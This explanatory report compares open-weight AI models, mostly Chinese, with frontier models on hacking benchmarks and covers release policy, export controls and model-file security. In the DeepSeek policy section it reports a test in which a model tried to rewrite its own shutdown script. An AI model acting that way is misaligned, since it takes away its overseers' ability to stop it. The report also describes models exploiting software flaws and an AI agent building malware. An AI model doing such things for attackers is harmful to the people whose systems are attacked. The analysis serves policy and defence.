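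Their first test was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. Each gives the model a version of V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. The model has to turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to taking full control, which means being able to run any code on the target. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports exact scores of 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3, 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never took full control, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

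GLM-5.2's score of 24.4 per cent is three points higher than its score in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. Small differences between test set-ups can evidently change a score by that much, but they can't account for a gap of 44 points.

The second test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It finished the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models had finished in six and seven of ten.

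One success in ten attempts leaves the true success rate uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 45 per cent. But an attacker doesn't need a high success rate if failed attempts have no consequences. At a true rate of 10 per cent, ten independent attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Failed attempts may set off alarms in a real network, whereas The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts. Its designers also built in a route for the attacker to find. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

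A separate evaluation supports this. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks much better than GLM-5.2, which hadn't solved any challenge in one of the company's test suites. On Irregular's hardest set, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solves.

### Is the lag shrinking?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, estimates that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

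The lower end comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security, with five attempts at each. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight need an expert with at least ten years of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

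The upper end comes from simulated networks. On one called The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall partway through because it lacks persistence rather than hacking skill. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so they may have slightly underestimated those models' abilities.

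The narrowing alone is weak evidence because the newer figure rests on two models. Estimates from other groups show no clear trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a general index. Its *Open-weight models* shows the average lag on that index growing slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four months in May 2026. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

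Another approach measures tasks by how long they would take a human. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The length of tasks the best models can handle has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An open model can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

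| Source | Date of estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hacking | A little over 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | 2026 | Hacking, by human task time | About 5.7 months |
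| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 151.6. GPT-5, released eight months before Kimi K2.6, scores 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months before it, scores 153.5. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it could be level with either model. Averaging over many models helps, but a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

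A lag measured in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. When closed models improve slowly, a model that is six months behind is nearly as good as the best. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. This left open-weight models much further behind in ability, although their own progress had not slowed.

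They have since matched part of that jump. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on November 4. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as Kimi K3 with further training, so Moonshot made the gains without building a new model from scratch. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

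*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on one network in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With so few runs, these differences don't show that either model is better. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos. Five months later, anyone in the world could download a model that performed about as well in these tests.

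By then closed models had improved further. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 got through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has no planted route for the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, with their hacking safeguards disabled. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. A lag of four to seven months would imply roughly the same date.

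No government has published a comparable estimate for Xiaomi or Meituan. Xiaomi reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 47.9 per cent on ExploitBench, higher than the 40.7 per cent that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September, so the lag would be five months or less. This is a rough guess, because Xiaomi and CAISI may have run the test differently, but it gives no reason to think that a phone maker's models lag further behind than those of a specialist AI company.

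### What publication changes

Nobody can recall published weights, and whoever runs a copy can remove its safeguards. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse and ban customers.

A developer can't take back weights it has published, so when nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, it has a reason to wait and decide later, even if the best guess is that the model is harmless. But waiting leaves users without the model in the meantime, and a competitor may publish first. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

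A test before release also can't establish the most that a model will ever do, because people find better ways to use the same weights. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. That is a closed model, but the effect doesn't depend on the weights being closed. Users of an open-weight model can also train it further, connect it to better tools, or wait for computing to get cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year.

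A published model can also become less dangerous over time, as software companies fix the flaws it can exploit and defenders get newer models. The harm a permanent release does therefore depends on how quickly its potential victims update their systems.

### Why the number of developers matters

One release is enough to make an ability available to everyone, so what matters is whether at least one capable developer publishes. Suppose five developers could each release a model with some dangerous ability, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent, so the chance of at least one release is about 83 per cent, even though each developer will probably not release.

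Persuading one of the five never to publish lowers the figure only to 76 per cent. Adding a sixth developer instead raises it to 88 per cent. This is why companies such as Xiaomi and Meituan matter for the spread of capabilities even when their models aren't the best.

The number of capable developers has grown. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, but noted that more and more Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. By June 2026, *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems.

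The 83 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption that developers decide independently, which is certainly wrong. Chinese developers answer to the same government, and one order from Beijing could stop all of them from publishing. Suppose there is an even chance that the government allows such releases. If it does, each developer publishes with probability 0.6, and if it doesn't, none do. Each developer still has a 30 per cent chance of publishing overall, but the chance of at least one release falls to about 49 per cent.

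Developers also share sources of progress. They read the same papers and compete for scarce chips, and the US government accuses several of them of distilling the same American models. Several companies may therefore become capable of a dangerous release in the same month if an important method becomes public, and several might fall behind together if the United States managed to cut off distillation.

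Competition can push the other way, because publishing is more tempting when most rivals hold back and the one company that publishes gets all the attention. If developers react to each other like this, the chance of at least one release is higher than 83 per cent, and in the extreme case it is certain. If each of the five developers has a 30 per cent chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release can be anywhere from 30 to 100 per cent, depending on how their decisions are linked.

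Companies' decisions about releasing weights are probably somewhat less alike because some of the companies have another main business. Xiaomi, for example, has less to lose than Moonshot from giving a model away, but a government order would bind both.

### Weighing the gains against misuse

Open-weight models make AI cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. The closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Customers of closed models may also benefit if competition forces prices down. But attackers get the same savings, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports security researchers' concern that advanced hacking is becoming dramatically cheaper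 and easier to obtain.

Open weights help research in ways that a closed service can't easily match. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires access to the weights. A downloaded model also stays the same, so others can repeat an experiment years later.

Defenders use these models as well. Z.ai has offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios, and Cisco has released open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its own breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes the company's head, Clem Delangue, who says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can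 change its defences.

An experiment by Epoch AI supports Papadatos on speed. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the published fixes for Firefox and up to 48 hours to attack the version people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, at about $1,000 each, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could have stolen a user's files and passwords just by getting them to open a web page.

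A beginner could not have repeated the result for $1,000, because Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including building the test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, has since fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

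Still, the experiment shows a problem with relying on the lag as a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Each vulnerability needs a fix, and each published fix can help an attacker with an open-weight model find the flaw. Defenders may therefore have only hours to distribute a fix once it is published, even though the lag gives them months to find flaws.

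On balance, the case for publishing weights is strong for most of what these models do, because a free model that is good at mathematics or office work puts people in little danger. For hacking, the case depends on who is defending. A browser maker with weekly updates can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and can keep fixes private until they are ready to ship. Neither measure helps much at a hospital that installs updates twice a year, and the hospital may never run an open-weight model of its own.

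## Whether the supply of open models will continue

A downloaded model keeps working for as long as its owner has hardware to run it. But an organisation that builds on one usually expects better versions, fixes and compatible software, and the developer can stop publishing at any time. So far Chinese developers have mostly kept publishing, and the export rules that Beijing drafted in October 2026 would let them continue. The supply of the strongest models is less certain, because Alibaba has kept its latest one closed and DeepSeek has set conditions for publishing its own.

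### When a developer closes its next version

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on its own servers, and the developer then offers the next version only as an online service. This causes problems later, but not immediately. The company still has the weights, and a licence such as Apache 2.0 grants its permissions permanently.

Fixes for older models are likely to stop first. When researchers find a prompt that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, the developer will probably correct only its newest version. A company using an older version then has to fine-tune the model itself or filter its inputs. The model's knowledge also becomes outdated. A search tool can supply recent laws and prices, but a coding model that learned an old version of a programming library will keep reverting to it.

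An open-weight model can also gradually become harder to run as the software around it changes. Companies run these models with programs such as vLLM, whose contributors write code for each model design and each kind of chip. They put most of their effort into models that many people use. Once most users leave a model, it may never work properly on new chips, and an update to the program may break it. A company can keep the old version of the program along with the model, but then it goes without security updates. Companies that rely on a hosting provider have even less protection, because the provider can drop an unpopular model to free its hardware.

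A company that checks its code with a frozen model will get no better at it while everyone else's models improve, including those attackers use. If hacking ability keeps growing at the rate the Lyptus study found, attackers' tools will be able to handle tasks about four times as long in a year as they can now.

The company could move to the developer's online service, but it may have chosen self-hosting to keep its data in-house. It could also switch to another open-weight model. Its fine-tuning won't carry over to a model with a different design, so it would have to train again and recheck its prompts and tools. It can reuse its training examples and tests, so they are worth maintaining. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* recommends keeping a backup provider.

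Many organisations would be affected if Alibaba stopped releasing open Qwen models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, reports that Hugging Face has more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, and that Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen.

### What Beijing has decided

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on advanced models with domestic AI companies. The talks may have covered open-weight models as well as closed ones, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). One idea, described in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, was to limit foreign users' ability to download weights but still let them use the models online. That would be close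 to the worst outcome for an organisation that self-hosts.

In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue, but Xi also called for stronger risk awareness and for AI that stays secure and controllable.

Cheung and Wang think Beijing is converging on "tiered governance", in which developers would release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review, and keep the most sensitive models in China. Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, proposed the clearest version in May at a roundtable held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under Chen's plan, developers would only have to file paperwork for general-purpose technology. Frontier technology would face export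 controls and a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish technology related to national security.

Cheung and Wang also explain why Beijing would want to keep most models open. China is short of computing power, and publishing a model lets developers elsewhere help improve it. Open weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to the model, and let Chinese banks, ministries and the military run it offline on confidential data. Developers have a commercial reason too. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said that a Chinese company has to open its models to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning its online service.

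Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, disagrees that the direction is clear. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he argues that Xi gave openness and security equal weight and that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. It could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 and didn't, so officials evidently thought the risk acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, since anyone who used a model to organise protest would still have to reach people through heavily monitored platforms. A major cyberattack might change their minds, as might proof that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Even then, officials might demand safer training instead of banning publication. They may also feel they have time, because new dangers will probably appear first in American companies'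 more advanced models.

The two readings differ less than they seem to, since Cheung and Wang accept that tiered governance was still a proposal in August. In October the government published a draft against which both readings can be checked.

On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) cites an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which said the thresholds for large models are more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than two trillion weights, or a capability ranking in the world's top ten. The draft would also restrict exports of models trained on what China classes as "important data" and ban exports of those trained on "core data".

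Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the size threshold. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about half the weights needed, and the first stage of its training probably took less than a tenth of 10²⁶ calculations. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is also under two trillion weights. Xiaomi could still qualify through the top-ten test, which is vaguer because a model's rank depends on who does the ranking.

A developer whose model crosses a threshold could still publish it. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview published by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that open-source releases of AI technology would get automatic licences, approved more or less on filing. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded. It also excludes online access, but installing a restricted model locally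 for a customer abroad would count as an export. A developer using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting anything on the draft list. The ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) requires them to declare details including the recipient, the destination country and the expected price. These details make little sense for a file that anyone can download free, so the form was probably designed for private deals. The CCTV-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered within a week and obtained the right to publish their models and license them abroad.

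Kimi K3.1 Pro was a harder test. Moonshot built it on Kimi K3, so it has well over two trillion weights. Britain's AISI found it about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks. In August, Webster had asked whether officials would really accept a Chinese release with Mythos-level hacking ability. Moonshot published the weights on schedule in early November, less than three weeks after the draft appeared, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.

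The ministry describes its approach as tiered, as Cheung and Wang expected, and it would ban exports of some technology outright. But an automatic licence is much weaker than the security review they expected for frontier models. Webster's view that Beijing hadn't settled the balance still looks sound, though the draft leans towards openness for now.

Two parts of the draft could become stricter. Officials would learn through registration and licensing which models companies want to publish, and the ministry could later replace automatic licences with a real review. The draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. A strong general-purpose model can do some of each, and if officials decided to treat one as a hacking tool, its developer might not get an automatic licence.

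### Limits that developers set themselves

Companies can also hold models back without an order from the government. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have each done this differently.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over the earlier Kimi K3, which had scored 33 per cent. Someone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power could try to train the missing skill back in. The cut probably makes the model a little less useful to attackers, but the AISI results suggest that it is still good at hacking.

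Moonshot opened its online service on October 23 and promised to release the weights by November 4. A 12-day delay hardly matters to most adopters, but until the weights are released, outsiders have to trust many claims from the developer that they can't check. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that "open-weight" describes only an intention during that time.

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3. The company says it will keep publishing weights, but it now requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for releasing it for download, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The conditions in the table come from 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article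 for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

| Level | The new model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, strict measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
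| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin |

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its online service, since a download doesn't include them. In an evaluation by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without filters and 12 per cent of the time with them. An adopter who runs the downloaded model without filters should plan for the higher figure.

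The levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose DeepSeek builds a model at L2 because it is better at hacking than any open-weight model. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 even though it hasn't changed. A good argument for this rule is that withholding an ability anyone can already download protects few people. But if every developer used it, each release would make the next one easier to approve, and no company would have to ask whether open-weight models overall had become too dangerous.

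The policy probably won't delay many of DeepSeek's models soon. In September, DeepSeek V4.1 Pro was well behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro in general ability. DeepSeek could still be ahead in one of the four risk areas, but a developer behind its open-weight rivals will mostly be at L1. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and staff, and can invite outside experts. Liu notes in the Yicai article that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

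Alibaba's choices seem to have more to do with business. Webster reports that it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only as an online service, then resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8 and sought a share of the revenue from companies that host them. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* that the company launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so it can serve many customers itself and sell them other things. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese reports of a January dispute inside the company between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about revenue from the online service.

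Alibaba's record is a better guide for adopters than Xi's speech. The company has changed its policy on releasing the weights of its best models more than once in a year, apparently without an order from Beijing, so a past release under a permissive licence is weak evidence that the next model will be released the same way. Even Xiaomi might stop releasing its models' weights if selling AI services became a serious business for it.

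### The American rule on remote access to chips

Developers also need computing power to train new models. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could get around the US limits on chip sales by renting the same chips in other countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) calls this a loophole. Megaspeed International, which has an office in Singapore, is one company suspected of selling such access.

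A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to close this loophole. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China. The rule applies wherever the chips are located, and it covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

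"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's rating on this measure is its speed, in trillions of calculations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips.

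That is plenty for a research project but very little for a leading model. The first stage of MiMo-V2.6-Pro's training would take an estimated 5 million chip-hours. With 760 chips, that stage would last about 6,600 hours, or nine months, and rivals would probably have overtaken the model by then. A developer could rent smaller groups of chips from several unconnected data centres, but the first stage of training needs chips that exchange data constantly. Splitting up the work is easier in reinforcement learning, where many copies of a model can attempt tasks separately.

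The rule's effect is limited because it doesn't cover Chinese chips. Meituan reportedly trained LongCat-2.0 on about 50,000 of them. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia, according to Cheung and Wang. If that ratio holds for Meituan's chips, its 50,000 were equivalent to about 12,500 Nvidia chips, still some 16 times the rule's limit if those were H100s. Liang also said that production capacity remains a constraint, so a Chinese developer that loses its rented chips has to compete with other Chinese developers for a limited domestic supply.

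The most likely result is slower progress, with larger companies such as Alibaba coping better than start-ups. Models due in early 2027 are probably already in training, so the effect may not show until later that year. The effect also depends on enforcement. According to the US export control agency's announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen the agency issue a rule written by someone else. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, Rhodium Group expects an outcome between strict enforcement and trading the controls away in negotiations with China.

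A shortage of chips could give Chinese developers another reason to publish their models' weights. Webster notes that they already struggle to serve their users while training the next model. If they release the weights, foreign hosts can use their own hardware to serve overseas customers, and the rule probably doesn't apply when a host runs a Chinese model for its own clients. The rule also formally removed a January 2025 US control on model weights. That control had covered only closed models, so no US export rule ever stopped anyone from publishing weights. Proposals to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States are separate from these export controls.

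### Substitutes from outside China

An adopter who wants a fallback outside China can already find one for ordinary work, but probably not for the hardest work. Chinese models led the open-weight rankings in December 2025 and have improved a lot since. In October, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reported a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, nearly double MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score a month earlier.

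OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is one of the easier alternatives to run. It has about 117 billion weights, fits on a single large AI chip, and is licensed under Apache 2.0. OpenAI reported scores of 80.1 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, and 62.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. Those scores are 11 and 13 points below CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which is ten months newer and far larger. OpenAI and CAISI ran the tests separately, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but gpt-oss-120b is clearly weaker. It may still be good enough to sort documents or draft replies, and a company that can't afford the hardware for a trillion-weight model may prefer it.

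In December 2025, the French company Mistral published Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, under an Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral said the model ranked sixth among open-weight models on Chatbot Arena at launch, which was a year ago.

Reflection AI, an American start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open models that could compete with DeepSeek's. An organisation considering Reflection's model, Beam, should test it on the same tasks as the Chinese model it would replace, and should consider that such a young company has little record of fixing and replacing its models. Nvidia has more of a record with its Nemotron models.

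An adopter that switches to a non-Chinese developer still depends on future releases. OpenAI went six years between publishing one language model's weights and the next, and it could do so again. Ai2's fully open OLMo models offer better protection because, if Ai2 stopped work, another group with enough money and skill could use the published data and code to retrain the models or build their successors. However, the largest model in the Olmo 3 series, from November 2025, has only 32 billion weights, so an adopter that chooses it gives up a good deal of ability.

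## Checking the files, the software and the host

A downloaded model is a folder of files, some of which can contain programs that do damage before the model answers any questions. Someone other than the developer may have altered the files before they reached the user, and the software that runs the model can also have flaws. Almost none of these problems depend on Xiaomi being based in China.

The table follows a model from the developer's upload to a running service.

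| Step | What an attacker or an error could change | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's upload | Someone with a stolen password could replace the files | The developer's signature |
| Weight files | A file could run a program when someone opens it | A format that holds only numbers |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Hidden instructions could enter every conversation | Comparison with the developer's original |
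| Configuration and loading code | The configuration could point to harmful code | Refusing the code, or reading it and running it in isolation |
| Compressed copy | Rounding could damage the model, or its maker could tamper with it | Compressing the original oneself |
| Serving software | A flaw could let an outsider take over the server | Prompt updates and a restricted network |
| Host | The host could run a different version or keep prompts | A contract and regular tests |

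### Why opening a file can run a program

PyTorch, the software library behind most language models, traditionally saves weights as pickle files, the standard format for saving objects in the Python programming language. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and some of the instructions can call functions. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs an operating-system command as soon as someone loads it, with all of that person's permissions.

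The safetensors format, which most leading open-weight models now use, leaves no room for such instructions. Each file begins with a plain list of its contents. An entry might record that a block called "layer 1" has 2 × 3 numbers of two bytes each, in the first 12 bytes of the data. The rest is numbers, which the loading software simply copies into memory. The software also rejects any file with bytes the list doesn't account for, so nobody can attach a program to the end.

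PyTorch can open pickle files in a restricted mode that accepts only numbers and a few other simple types. This is much safer than opening them normally, but in April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that a specially made file could run code even in this mode. PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw.

Other formats that avoid pickle have had similar problems. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, whose makers presented their loading methods as secure. All six let a model file run any code. Keras describes a model's layers in a text file, and the researchers listed Python's function for starting programs as if it were a layer. Keras then called the function while building the model, so the text file was as dangerous as a pickle file even though it contained no code.

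The developers have since patched these flaws. Few people use Keras or Skops for large language models, so the findings matter here mainly as a warning against relying on the word "safe". Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

### Code that comes with the model

A safetensors file doesn't contain the code that runs the model. For common designs, that code is already in libraries such as Hugging Face's Transformers. A new design may come with its own Python files, which Transformers runs only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option.

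*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The model's folder includes a Python file that describes its configuration, and the study's sample program turns on the option to load that file. DeepSeek's file isn't malicious, but the same option would also run an attacker's file. In the online discussions that the researchers studied, some developers thought the option only let the library read extra information about a model.

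Siddiq and colleagues also counted models with custom code on five sharing sites. They found it in 1.74 per cent of Hugging Face's 2.1 million models, 3.2 per cent of those on OpenCSG, and 4.65 per cent of those on Alibaba's ModelScope. Across all five sites, including two much smaller ones, they found about 46,000 models with custom code.

Most of that code is probably harmless. One tool reported problems in 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face models with custom code, but nearly four-fifths of its findings concerned a common programming statement that is rarely dangerous. A malware detector matched 7 per cent of these models, mostly because it detected a 3D graphics format. The study is good evidence that many models require people to run strangers' code, but it doesn't show how much of the code is malicious.

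Attackers have used this route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake version of Meta's Llama that the security company JFrog found in November. Its configuration file pointed to Python code that stole passwords and access keys, and the code ran before the software read any weights. An AI agent built the model and tested it on its own machine, so the code stole the agent's own secrets first. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

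A month earlier, Antipov (2026) reported on fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers (*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). One of the most popular copies contained no model.

The simplest protection is to leave the option off and wait until the library supports the new design. An organisation that can't wait can have a programmer read the code first. It should then set its software to load only that version, because the owner of the repository can change the files later.

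### What scanners miss

Hugging Face scans every upload for known threats. Siddiq and colleagues compared five model-hosting sites in October 2025 and found that only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning. ModelScope and PyTorch Hub were among the four without it. None of the five isolated custom code while it ran.

To test the scanning, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a working attack for each of their six flaws, with Hugging Face's permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and the sixth never got a label because one scanner didn't finish. None of the scanners supported the format of the two "Safe" files. One scanner detected a malicious pickle file with the usual .pkl ending but missed the same file when the researchers changed the ending to .skops.

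The scanners also labelled a harmless model "Unsafe". People who see too many false alarms learn to ignore the real ones. Yet in the researchers' survey, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site with scanners. A "Safe" label means only that the scanners found nothing they recognised, but a warning is still a good reason to stop and check the model.

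### Compressed copies from other people

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is too large for most people's hardware even at 8 bits per weight, so many users look for more heavily compressed versions, often made by volunteers with no connection to the developer. A popular format for these versions is GGUF, which puts the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template in one file. The chat template is a short program that arranges each conversation into the model's input format.

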